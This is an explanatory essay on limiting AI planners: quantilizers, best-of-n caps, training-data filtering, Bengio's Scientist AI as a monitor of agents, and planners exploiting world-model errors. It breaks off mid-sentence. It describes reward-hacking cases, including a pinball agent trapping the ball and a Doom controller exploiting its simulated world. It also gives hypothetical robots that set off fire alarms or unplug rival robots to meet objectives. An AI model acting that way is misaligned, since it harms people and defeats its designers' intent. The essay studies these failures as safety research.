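Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent called a quantilizer (summarized in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015). A quantilizer needs an objective and a trusted proposal distribution, such as the probability that a person would choose each plan. It ranks plans by how well they meet the objective, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks at random from the plans it kept.

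Suppose human porters used to deliver the parcels, and the robot has learned how likely they are to take each route. With $q = 0.01$, the robot picks from the best-scoring 1% of what the porters would do. Discarding the other 99% makes each remaining route 100 times as likely as before. If $\pi_0(p)$ is the porters' probability of choosing plan $p$ and $Q(p)$ is the robot's, then $Q(p) \le \pi_0(p)/q$ for every plan. Let $h(p)$ be the harm a plan does, which can't be negative. The robot's expected harm is then

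$$\sum_p Q(p)\,h(p) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_p \pi_0(p)\,h(p).$$

If the porters cause an average of 0.000001 serious accidents per decision, the robot causes at most 0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001. At 100 decisions a day, the porters would have an accident about once in 27 years, and the robot would, in the worst case, have one about every 100 days.

This works even if nobody knows $h$, and the bound doesn't depend on the world model. When the engineer adds the fire-safety manual, the alarm route may rise to the top of the ranking, and a maximizer would then set off the alarm on every delivery. But if a porter would set it off one time in a million, the robot does so at most one time in 10,000. The proof does require the trusted distribution to stay the same. If the robot starts predicting what porters who had read the manual would do, the new knowledge changes its proposals as well as its ranking.

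Taylor also proved that no method with the same cap achieves a higher expected score than a quantilizer, because a quantilizer gives the highest-scoring plans as much probability as the cap allows.

An older idea is to build an agent that accepts any good enough plan. Such an agent might build a maximizer to do its work, because a maximizer's results would certainly be good enough. A quantilizer is unlikely to build a maximizer if the people it imitates hardly ever would.

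### Long tasks and hidden benefits

MIRI warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly over repeated decisions. If the robot makes two decisions and picks each from the best eighth of the porters' choices, a particular pair of choices can become 64 times as likely as it was when the porters chose. If the robot treats the pair as one plan, the factor is only 8. With $q = 0.01$ and five separate decisions, the factor can reach 10 billion.

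This is harmless if each decision does its damage separately, because the total then stays within $1/q$ times the porters' total. It matters when the damage comes from a combination of decisions. For example, a program might buy or sell one share every minute while another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and later runs the result as software. Each trade is ordinary, but a long enough series could encode any program.

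The guarantee can also fail when an objective leaves out benefits. Porters' detours might sometimes do great good that nobody records, such as finding an injured person, and sometimes do great harm, so that the two cancel on average. A quantilizer could keep the harmful detours and drop the helpful ones. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that if the unmeasured effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation keeps any guarantee.

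Carey also compared quantilizers with imitators and reinforcement learners in three games. The imitators learned from recordings of human play, and the quantilizers learned only from the recordings that scored best on a flawed objective.

| Game | Flawed objective | What the reinforcement learner did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain Car | Be as far to the right as possible | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish |
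| Hopper | Lean forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Score points, with no penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

The quantilizers did better than the reinforcement learners in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, with $q = 0.01$, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Video Pinball was the only game that met the conditions of the guarantee. Most of the protection in these tests seems to have come from copying people.

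### The cap that comes with best-of-n sampling

Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar cap. A plan can be chosen only if at least one of the $n$ draws produces it, so its chance of being chosen is at most $n$ times its chance on a single draw. Best-of-100 therefore can't make any plan more than 100 times as likely, the same limit as a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$. A commenter on the post *explained simply quantilizers* describes best-of-$n$ as simpler to build than a quantilizer and almost as good.

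The usual measure of the overall change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each plan the new procedure might choose, take the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the plan has become, then average over the procedure's choices. The unit is the nat. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_0) \;\le\; \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

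where $\pi^{(n)}$ is the distribution of the winning plan.

The formula is easiest to derive when no two draws ever tie. Let $u$ be the share of plans that a given plan outscores. Choosing the best of $n$ draws makes that plan $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely, and the average of $\ln u$ over winners is $-1/n$. The divergence is the average of $\ln(nu^{n-1})$ over winners, which is therefore $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. This formula can greatly overstate the divergence when the same outputs recur often, though researchers had often treated it as exact in every case. With only two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds about 0.69 nats, however many samples the planner draws.

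| Plans drawn | Largest possible increase in a plan's probability | Divergence, at most | Chance of choosing a one-in-a-million plan that beats all others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 times | 1.4 nats | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 100 times | 3.6 nats | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 times | 5.9 nats | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 times | 12.8 nats | 63% |

### Why reinforcement learning has no such cap

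Best-of-n sampling draws from the same proposal distribution for every decision, whereas each round of reinforcement learning changes the distribution that the previous round produced.

Suppose engineers let the robot choose routes by best-of-100, train it to imitate its own choices, and repeat. If the robot always chooses the alarm route when it is among the 100 candidates, the route's probability can rise from one in a million to 1 in 10,000 after one round, 1 in 100 after two and 63% after three. Each round can raise the probability by at most a factor of 100, but these factors multiply across rounds. Developers do train models on best-of-n choices, and Beirami and colleagues note that Meta did so with its language model Llama 2.

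The usual penalty for drifting from the original habits doesn't cap how many times more likely a plan can become either, because it depends on the average change, which can stay small while one plan becomes much more common. Raising the alarm route from one in a million to 1 in 100 makes it 10,000 times as likely but adds only about 0.08 nats of divergence. Best-of-100 can reach 3.6 nats, yet it can't make any plan more than 100 times as likely. Heavy-tailed errors in an objective do damage under the penalty because it limits only the average change.

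### When the trusted plans include bad ones

Capping how much more likely a harmful plan can become helps little if such plans are already common. Suppose the porters briefly block a fire exit on 2% of deliveries because it saves time, and the objective doesn't penalize this. With $q = 0.01$, the upper bound on the robot's rate of blocking exits is 0.02/0.01, or 200%, so every route in the best 1% might block an exit.

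Subtle flaws may be common in demanding work. A correct payment program has to get every step right, but a program with one hidden flaw can vary freely everywhere else, so many more flawed programs than correct ones may pass the tests. If 99 out of 100 high-scoring programs in the trusted distribution contain such a flaw, a quantilizer will usually pick a flawed one.

The method also becomes less useful as tasks get harder. If people would find a working design only once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer needs a $q$ of about one in a billion to find it reliably. The cap then allows a billionfold increase in harm, and finding the top plans by sampling takes billions of draws. A reply in the comments on a newsletter by Forethought, a research organization, describes training a quantilizer as an open problem. One commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* thinks building one from a language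 model would be easy, but expects it to perform too poorly for practical use.

### Leaving dangerous facts out of the training data

Other researchers have tried to limit what the model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological threats from the training text, then trained language models on it from scratch. They were concerned about models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the network. Anyone can download and retrain such a model, so its safeguards have to survive tampering.

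The strict filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words, which was about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the last. A milder version used a small classifier network to recheck the documents flagged in the last phase and restored about half of them. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the 6.9-billion-parameter models.

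O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They discarded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, because always picking the longest answer got 46% of the original test right. On a version that scored each answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not fall. The check on harmless biology used school and college questions but excluded virology and medical genomics, which overlap with the filtered topics, so it doesn't measure how much less useful the filtered models would be to a virologist.

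The filtered models substantially resisted learning the missing knowledge during 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text the filter had removed. That was more than ten times as much training as models with earlier safeguards had withstood.

Those earlier safeguards include unlearning, which tries to suppress knowledge after a model has acquired it. O'Brien and colleagues tested a method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a network's internal activity only on harmful topics. At first it worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions. But further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it, while the same training did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of those topics. This is probably because later training often hides an ability without removing it, as Jain and colleagues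 found in 2023, so a little more training can bring it back.

Teaching the models false biology did not work either. The researchers had another language model rewrite the dangerous documents to include errors, but training the filtered models on the rewritten documents often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents still taught the models enough about biology to guess well.

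### Looking facts up and working them out

Filtering did not stop the models from using facts they were given. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a paper's abstract with each of 1,000 questions, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination held up when the models were retrained and then questioned with the documents supplied.

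The researchers reply that a person with a search tool could find the same facts without the model. That is more reassuring about misuse by people than about an agent that pursues a flawed objective, because the agent can use a fact in its plans as soon as it reads it.

An agent can also infer things it was never told. A parcel robot without the fire-safety manual might watch a fire drill and notice that the doors unlock. Filtering suits biological threats partly because a word list can catch their specialized vocabulary. But almost any description of a robot implies that it delivers nothing while switched off, so filtering out that kind of knowledge would require removing a great deal of ordinary text.

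Ignorance can also cause problems. The robot needed the manual to keep clear of emergency exits, and without it might set off the alarm by accident. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers who host a model themselves could reduce such problems by filtering its training data, then connecting it to a database of sensitive material only for trusted users. The same arrangement could give a planner only the facts a task requires, if someone can tell in advance which facts those are.

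### A world model without goals

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. Their proposed Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but has very few ways to act and no goals. It has two components. The first is a world model, which generates theories that might explain the available data and assigns each a probability. The second uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. Scientist AI therefore keeps $M$ from the planning formula but does not search for the plan with the highest $U$.

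Training a powerful predictor that doesn't acquire goals is difficult. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes two measures that LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, has chosen to keep goals from forming. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain what people write without adopting their aims. Training also never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. If it did, a system that forecasts elections might learn to publish self-fulfilling forecasts.

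*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team that Bengio leads, gives a formal version of the argument. Serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers. Nothing in the training pushes towards that, so it should be very unlikely under the paper's assumptions. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make such a predictor safer, because each question has one correct probability given the data and more training brings the predictor closer to it. Any real system will only approximate those probabilities.

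A Scientist AI could also supervise ordinary agents. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor estimates the likely consequences, and a separate layer allows the installation only if the estimates meet fixed safety thresholds. Bengio has said that such a supervisor must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. His proposal therefore conflicts with data filtering, because a supervisor can't predict that the alarm route would empty the building without information about what the alarm does.

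The main objection is that a predictor needs little added to become a planner. A short program could list routes for the parcel robot, use the Scientist AI to predict the outcome of each, score the outcomes and carry out the best route. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people could turn their system into an agent in much this way, and propose technical safeguards, security and laws to prevent it. The guarantees in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* likewise cover only goals that arise inside the predictor. If somebody attaches a flawed objective from outside, added knowledge becomes dangerous again.

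LawZero started with about $30 million and wanted to demonstrate its method before training at the scale of the leading AI companies. Canada has since committed 150 million Canadian dollars to the project and Germany 100 million euros, according to the Polish news report *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* (TVN24).

### Four questions that evidence can address

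The disagreement about richer world models is partly about what planners do in practice, and people on different sides expect different results on four points.

1. Does a more accurate world model stop a planner from exploiting the model's errors? Supporters of richer models expect it to, with fewer accidents as a result. People who worry about added knowledge can agree, but they expect harmful plans that really work to remain. Turner's account suggests that a planner that stays close to familiar actions will exploit few errors even with a poor model. Supporters of limits expect a hard enough search to find whatever errors are left.

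2. Does search on an exact model find strategies that people had missed? Those who fear added knowledge expect many, including some that nobody would have thought to forbid. Supporters of richer models expect the new strategies to be simply better ones wherever the objective is complete. On Turner's account, a program that starts from human examples and considers few alternatives should find fewer than one that explores freely. Supporters of limits expect the number to grow with the amount of search.

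3. Do language models search for plans, or do they repeat human ones? If knowledge is the main danger, capable models should increasingly find workable plans that no person wrote down. If habits matter most, their plans should stay close to what training made common, even when researchers draw many samples. Supporters of limits expect extra samples to uncover rare plans slowly and heavy training to make some of them common. Supporters of richer models have less at stake here, because their prediction is about which plans a model prefers once it has thought of them.

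4. Do language-model agents at work reach their goals by unintended technical routes? People who worry about added knowledge expect this to happen more often as agents learn more about the computers they run on. Supporters of richer models expect it less often as agents get better at understanding what users mean, provided that developers make this understanding count. Turner's account implies that two agents with the same knowledge can behave very differently if their training rewarded different habits. Supporters of limits predict fewer such routes when developers withhold information or access, or restrict the search.

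## Do better models stop planners from exploiting model errors?

Suppose the parcel robot compares 1,000 routes that would each take exactly 10 minutes. Its world model predicts the time for each route with a random error that follows a bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 minute. The robot takes the route with the shortest predicted time, which is about 6.8 minutes on average, so it arrives about 3.2 minutes later than predicted. With only 10 routes to compare, it would arrive about 1.5 minutes later than predicted.

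This is the optimizer's curse again, with the error in the world model instead of the objective. The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, and errors in the model move overestimated plans up the ranking, so the predicted value of the chosen plan is probably too high.

Learned models usually have worse errors than these. They are most accurate in situations similar to their training data, and a neural network can be wildly wrong about anything else. Many planners also concentrate their search around errors. In the cross-entropy method, which V-JEPA 2's robot arm uses, each round draws new candidate plans close to the best ones from the previous round. If a plan scored well because of an error, the next round tries variations on it, some of which will exploit the error more fully. *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models* (Boney, Kannala and Ilin, 2019)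 describes how an effective optimizer can choose actions that earn very high rewards in the model but not in reality.

Long plans make the problem worse because each prediction depends on the one before. A small early error can take the simulation into a situation the training data didn't cover, where the next error is likely to be larger.

### Monsters that never fired

In the best-known example, from *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent on a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 over 100 attempts counts as solving the task.

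Ha and Schmidhuber's agent had three parts. One network compressed each picture into a short list of numbers. A second network, the world model, learned from recordings of random play to predict the next list and whether the player would die. A very small controller chose the moves. They trained the controller entirely inside the world model's simulation of the game, then tested it in the real game.

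In early experiments, the controller learned to move so that the imagined monsters never fired during some attempts. If a fireball started to form, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it. These tricks worked only in the dream, because they relied on movements that the world model handled wrongly. The model was a rough copy of the game and couldn't even keep track of the number of monsters.

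The controller could also read the world model's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to seeing inside the game engine's memory. In a car-racing game, where they trained the controller on the real track, this access raised the average score from 632 to 906. It became a problem in Doom because the world model also supplied the score.

To fix this, they made the dream less predictable. The world model gives a probability distribution over what comes next, and a temperature setting controls how randomly the simulation draws from it.

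| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller nearly reached the maximum score in the dream but did slightly worse in the real game than random moves, which averaged 210. Higher temperatures made the tricks unreliable, because they depended on an exact series of predictions and failed when the predictions varied. Higher temperatures also made the dream harder than the game, because fireballs moved less predictably and the agent sometimes died for no apparent reason. At 1.30 the dream was so hard that the controller learned less.

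Choosing the temperature by dream score would have meant picking 0.10, the worst setting in the table. The researchers had to test in the real game to find that 1.15 was best.

### A ball through the bottom of a cup

Later models were more accurate, but planners still exploited their errors. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) trained world models of five simulated systems, ranging from a pole on a cart to a humanoid. The training data included both random and skilled behaviour. Because the systems were simulated, the researchers could also plan with the exact simulator and compare the results.

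In one task, the planner has to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The learned models predicted collisions between the ball and the cup correctly for most ordinary sequences of movements. Yet the planner often found a sequence for which they predicted that the ball would pass through the bottom of the cup, and one such error was enough for it to exploit. For the humanoid, it found movements that the models predicted would leave the body floating in midair.

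The planner often predicted more reward than it received when it used the learned models, but rarely when it used the exact simulator. On the humanoid task, where all the learned models failed, they led it to overestimate its reward at almost every step. On the other four systems the overestimates were usually small, and the planner received only slightly less reward than it did with the exact simulator. A model can therefore have exploitable errors and still be good enough for the task.

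A model's average prediction error was a poor predictor of how well a planner would do with it. When Lutter and colleagues trained models to predict many steps ahead, the error kept falling, but on two systems the reward eventually fell too. For the ball and cup, the planner earned a high reward only with a model that simulated time in coarse steps, although that model's error was about ten times that of models with finer steps. The planner needs a model in which the cup is solid, but the model doesn't have to predict exactly where the ball goes after it bounces off the cup.

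### Several models and a penalty for doubt

One common defence is an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to match where the data determine the answer and to differ elsewhere. PETS, a method from 2018, scores each plan by its average reward across the ensemble. Suppose one of the parcel robot's five networks predicts that it can drive through a wall and score 15 points, while the other four predict that it gets stuck and scores −15. The average is −9, so the robot goes another way.

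Lutter and colleagues found that ensembles doubled the reward on the ball-and-cup task for one type of model, and raised it by up to 20% on the other systems that the models could handle. Using more than five networks added little. They concluded that ensembles aren't enough to prevent exploitation, which makes sense because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

A planner can also treat disagreement as a warning. MOPO and MOReL, two methods from 2020 for learning from a fixed set of recordings, make the planner pessimistic about anything the recordings don't settle. In the simplest version, the reward for action $a$ in situation $s$ becomes

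$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ measures the uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL also turns very uncertain steps into dead ends, which the simulated agent can't leave.

Boney and colleagues detect unfamiliar steps with a separate network, trained on the same recordings as the world model. This network gives each imagined step an energy, a number that is low for steps like those in the recordings and high for others. The planner subtracts a multiple of this energy from the reward. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, planning with a PETS ensemble earned an average of 10,955 points, and adding the energy penalty raised this to 13,052. Results varied a lot, with standard deviations of about 2,800, but they suggest that the ensemble still had errors that the planner could exploit. The penalty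 made no difference on three simpler tasks.

The researchers also compared imagined and real rewards early in training. Without a penalty, the planner chose movements with high imagined rewards that it didn't get in reality. With the penalty, the imagined and real rewards stayed close, and the real result was better.

Pessimism also discourages good plans that nobody has tried, because it penalizes unfamiliar steps. When Boney and colleagues trained their agent from scratch, it learned the half-cheetah task fastest, but PETS and methods without a world model eventually overtook it. They think it fell behind because it lacked a good way to explore.

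### Shorter and simpler plans

If each predicted step has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, a 5-step prediction goes wrong about 5% of the time and a 100-step prediction about 63% of the time. MBPO, a method from 2019, therefore runs many short simulations that start from situations the agent has been in. It accounts for later consequences with a learned estimate of future reward. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead varies the length, so the agent plans further ahead where the model's accumulated error is small.

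*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) compares exploiting model errors to overfitting, in which a statistical model fits the noise in its data. Statisticians prevent overfitting by using simpler models, and a planner can similarly restrict itself to simpler policies, for example by reducing the discount factor γ or using a smaller network to choose actions.

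The planner can also assume that it will sometimes act at random. If a plan that exploits a model error needs 20 exact movements in a row, and the planner assumes that each has a 10% chance of being replaced by another, the plan works only about 12% of the time even in the model. On randomly generated test problems, Arumugam and colleagues found that a moderate amount of assumed randomness worked best, and that the best amount fell as the model learned from more data.

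They also prove a general result about the size of the set of policies. Let $V_M(p)$ be the value of policy $p$ in the real environment and $V_{\hat M}(p)$ its value in the model. If the planner picks the policy that looks best in the model from an allowed set $\Pi$, its loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

$$\Big[\max_{p} V_M(p) - \max_{p\in\Pi} V_M(p)\Big] + 2\max_{p\in\Pi}\big|V_M(p)-V_{\hat M}(p)\big|.$$

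The first part is the loss from not considering every policy, and it shrinks or stays the same as the set of policies grows. The second part is the loss that the model's errors can cause. It grows or stays the same, because a larger set may include a policy that the model gets more badly wrong. A more accurate model reduces the second part, so the planner can consider more policies before the added loss outweighs the gain.

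### Fresh data

The most direct remedy is to let the agent try its plans and retrain the model on the results. Boney and colleagues do this after every episode. If the parcel robot's model predicts that it can drive through a wall, one attempt provides the data to correct the prediction. Planning is in effect an efficient test of the model, because it tends to expose errors that would change the agent's choices. With retraining and the energy penalty, the half-cheetah ran well after about 17 minutes of simulated experience.

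This approach requires tolerating failed attempts, though, which is easier in a simulator than in an occupied building. The new data also cluster around what the agent already does. Lutter and colleagues point out that a model trained this way specializes in one task, so engineers can't rely on it to stay accurate if they change the reward.

### Planning inside learned models in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems combine several of these remedies. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) describes a planner that starts with five action sequences from a trained policy and adjusts them to raise their predicted score. The planner simulates only three steps and uses a learned estimate of the rewards after that. It also subtracts a penalty when several such estimates disagree. Across 24 simulated control tasks, its average score was about 20% higher than that of BMPC, the system it was built on. It needed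 only 15 predictions per decision, compared with 9,216 for the search it replaced.

The uncertainty penalty contributed little to this. Spieler and Behnke removed one component at a time on four tasks:

| Task | Full planner | Without the penalty | Without the trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swinging up a two-part pendulum | 596 | 583 | 554 |
| Running humanoid | 531 | 524 | 7 |
| Pressing a button (success rate) | 67% | 100% | 70% |
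| Humanoid reaching for a target | 4,348 | 4,239 | 842 |

Each result comes from three training runs, so the small differences may be due to chance. The researchers attribute the penalty's small effect to BMPC's estimates of future reward, which were already fairly accurate. The penalty mattered more when they also used the planner during training. But when they added the penalty to the search in TD-MPC2, an older system that tends to overestimate future rewards, performance fell in all three groups of tasks.

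The trained policy mattered much more, at least for the humanoids. This fits Turner's view that habits account for much of an agent's behavior, but it isn't clear evidence that habits prevent exploitation, because without the policy the planner had to start from random movements and may have failed to find a way for a humanoid to run. Spieler and Behnke also found that planning further ahead sometimes made results worse, possibly because the model was less accurate beyond the length of its training examples.

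Other systems train an agent entirely inside a learned model, as Ha and Schmidhuber did. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from recordings of human play, and practised only inside its world model. Collecting diamonds takes a far longer sequence of actions than dodging fireballs, so better models have clearly made this kind of training more useful. Success at a task shows that the remaining errors didn't prevent it, but not how the model would rank other plans.

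### Why an imperfect model is exploitable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation in terms of how models rank policies. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the total discounted reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect if the world follows transition model $T$. A real environment $T$ and a learned model $T'$ are exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

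By this definition, a model that overrates every route by 3 points is harmless because the ranking stays the same, but errors of at most half a point can make a model exploitable if they reverse the order of two routes.

The main theorem says that if the agent can adjust its policy slightly in every direction, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does, or either the model or reality rates them all the same. The argument can be pictured with a map on which each point is a policy and the height of the ground is its expected reward, with one landscape for reality and another for the model. If a step goes uphill in one landscape and downhill in the other, reality and the model rank the policies at its two ends in opposite orders. To rule out every such step, the two landscapes must slope in the same direction at every point. The paper proves that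 they then rank all policies in the same order.

Restricting the agent to good policies doesn't help, because the theorem also holds for the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best. It also holds for nearly deterministic policies. For a finite list of policies, the paper finds no general rule for when an imperfect model is safe.

Like the similar theorem about objectives, this one doesn't say how large the reversal is or whether it would ever affect a planner's choice.

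### A safe planning horizon

The paper therefore adds a tolerance, ε, and counts a reversal only if reality and the model each favour a different policy by more than ε. It measures the model's error by δ, the most that the model can be wrong about the probability of any outcome of a single step. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than the tolerance is possible as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is no longer than

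$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For a tolerance of 1, the most an agent can earn in one step, this simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A model with δ = 0.01, which is never wrong about a probability by more than 1 percentage point, has a safe horizon of 11. A model with δ = 0.0001 has a safe horizon of 101. Making the horizon about ten times as long therefore takes a model a hundred times as accurate.

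The paper uses an example to prove that the limit can't be any higher. The example also works for a walking robot that earns 1 point for each step it stays upright and can use either of two gaits. One gait is completely safe, while the other has a 1% chance at each step of a fall from which the robot can't get up. The world model swaps the risks of the two gaits.

| Risk of falling per step (δ) | Effective horizon | Real value of the safe gait | Real value of the risky gait |
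| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 101 | 50.5 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 101 | 100 |

The robot always picks the risky gait. In the first and third rows, it loses 1 point as a result, which is exactly the tolerance. In the second row, the planner looks too far ahead for the quality of its model, and the robot loses half the available reward through the same mix-up.

Even with this guarantee, the policy with the highest predicted value can be as much as 2 points worse than the best policy, because each prediction can be off by up to 1 point at the safe horizon. Engineers also can't easily find δ, because it is the largest error for any action in any situation, including situations that nobody has recorded. The ball-and-cup models, for example, might have passed a test of average error even with a hole in the cup. The theorem also covers only worlds with a finite number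 of situations and actions. However, it describes the worst case, and many tasks will allow longer plans.

### Why better models justify longer plans

Before this formula existed, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that a planner with limited data often does better in reality if it plans over a shorter horizon than its real task requires.

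To explain this, they fixed the rewards and counted the policies that could be best under some possible model of the world. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so there is one such policy if no actions tie. Raising γ can add policies to this set but never removes any. With 10 situations and 2 actions in each, there are 1,024 policies that always take the same action in the same situation. For large enough γ, at least 256 of them could be best. A short-sighted planner has fewer policies to choose from, so errors in its model have fewer chances to make the wrong one look best.

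The growth can be slower in practice. When Arumugam and colleagues generated random worlds of this size, the number of different best policies rose gradually from 1 to only about 20.

Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 random problems, with the planner building its model from between 5 and 50 short recordings. An intermediate γ tended to work best, and the best γ rose with the amount of data.

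A more accurate model thus removes false plans and gives engineers a reason to let the planner look further ahead, which adds plans that work but whose benefits come late. With four actions available at each step, there are about 4 million sequences of 11 steps and about $6\times10^{60}$ sequences of 101 steps. This comparison is rough because an effective horizon is not a fixed number of steps, and most of the longer sequences would be pointless.

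Some of the added plans will be unintended. Suppose engineers improve a warehouse robot's model only to stop it from bumping into shelves, but the improvement also lengthens its effective horizon from 11 one-minute steps to 101. The robot could spend 20 minutes unplugging the other robots, losing 1 point per minute, and then gain 60 points by taking over their jobs. With the shorter horizon, the discounted loss is 9.4 points and the discounted gain is 8.9, so the robot doesn't unplug them. With the longer horizon, the loss is 18.2 and the gain is 49.2, so it does.

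A longer horizon can also prevent harm. If the objective penalizes late deliveries across the whole warehouse, a robot that plans far enough ahead can predict that the unplugged robots will make many deliveries late. With a shorter horizon, it might not count deliveries that are an hour away.

### An accurate model with an incomplete objective

The remedies for exploitation work because a false plan doesn't do what the model predicts. They have much less effect on an unintended plan that does. For the parcel robot, compare a plan to drive through a wall with the plan to set off the fire alarm so that the doors unlock:

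| Remedy | Driving through a wall | Setting off the fire alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More accurate model | The predicted score falls | The predicted score stays high |
| Ensemble | The networks probably disagree | The networks agree if the data cover the alarm |
| Penalty for unfamiliar steps | Usually rules the plan out | Rules the plan out only if the data say little about alarms |
| Shorter horizon | Leaves less room for errors to build up | Rules the plan out only if it pays off late |
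| Fresh data | The attempt fails and corrects the model | The attempt succeeds and confirms the model |

The penalty for unfamiliar steps may still give some protection, since many harmful plans are also unusual. But it measures how well the data cover a step, not how much harm the step does. If a courier firm's records include thousands of manual corrections to the delivery database, the model can predict the effect of a false entry with confidence, and the penalty will hardly lower the score of a plan that includes one.

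Supporters of richer models are therefore right that accuracy prevents one kind of accident, but it does not rule out harmful plans that would work. People who worry about added knowledge can also argue from this evidence that engineers who trust a model more have good reason to let the planner search further with it. However, none of these experiments measured how often the extra plans are harmful, and the test problems were mostly games and simulated bodies with little to damage.

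*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also shows formally that repairing the model can't replace repairing the objective. Every case of model exploitation has a counterpart in which the model is correct and the objective is wrong, but the reverse isn't true. In the paper's counterexample, one objective rewards pressing one button and another rewards pressing a second button. No error in a world model could produce this difference, because the reward for pressing a button doesn't depend on what happens next. With a perfect model, δ is zero and the safe horizon has no limit, but the formula counts only losses in the reward that the planner is already pursuing, even if that reward is for the wrong button.

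## Does search on an exact model find strategies people had missed?

The rules of chess and Go specify exactly what each move does to the board, so a program that plans with those rules can't make the kind of error that let a simulated ball pass through a cup. Winning is also the only objective. These games therefore show what search adds when the effect of each move and the goal are both certain.

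### Solving chess endings backwards

An endgame tablebase contains the result of every chess position with only a few pieces left. To build one, a program marks every checkmate and works backwards. A position is a win if at least one move leads to a position the opponent must lose, and a loss if every move leads to one the opponent can win. The program has no learned policy and considers every possible plan. The tables for seven pieces, counting the kings, cover about 420 trillion positions.

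For more than a century, chess players thought that a knight could usually hold a draw against two bishops, largely because of a defensive position that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published in 1851. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson calculated that the bishops can break this defence and win from almost every position, though they may need 66 moves. The seven-piece tables include a forced checkmate that takes 549 moves.

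Nobody can search every possible game of chess or Go. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate that chess has about 35 legal moves per position and games of about 80 moves, while Go has about 250 legal moves per position and games of about 150 moves. That gives roughly $10^{123}$ possible games of chess and $10^{360}$ of Go. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second at its peak. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out that it also relied on about 8,000 features to judge positions, many of them based on expert knowledge.

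### How AlphaGo chooses a move

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in its first professional match than Deep Blue had, because it searched more selectively. Its engineers trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from strong players' games to predict the next move, which it did correctly 57% of the time. They also trained a value network to estimate who would win from a given position.

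AlphaGo's search consists of many simulations. Each one starts at the current position and moves down the tree, picking at every step the move with the highest value of

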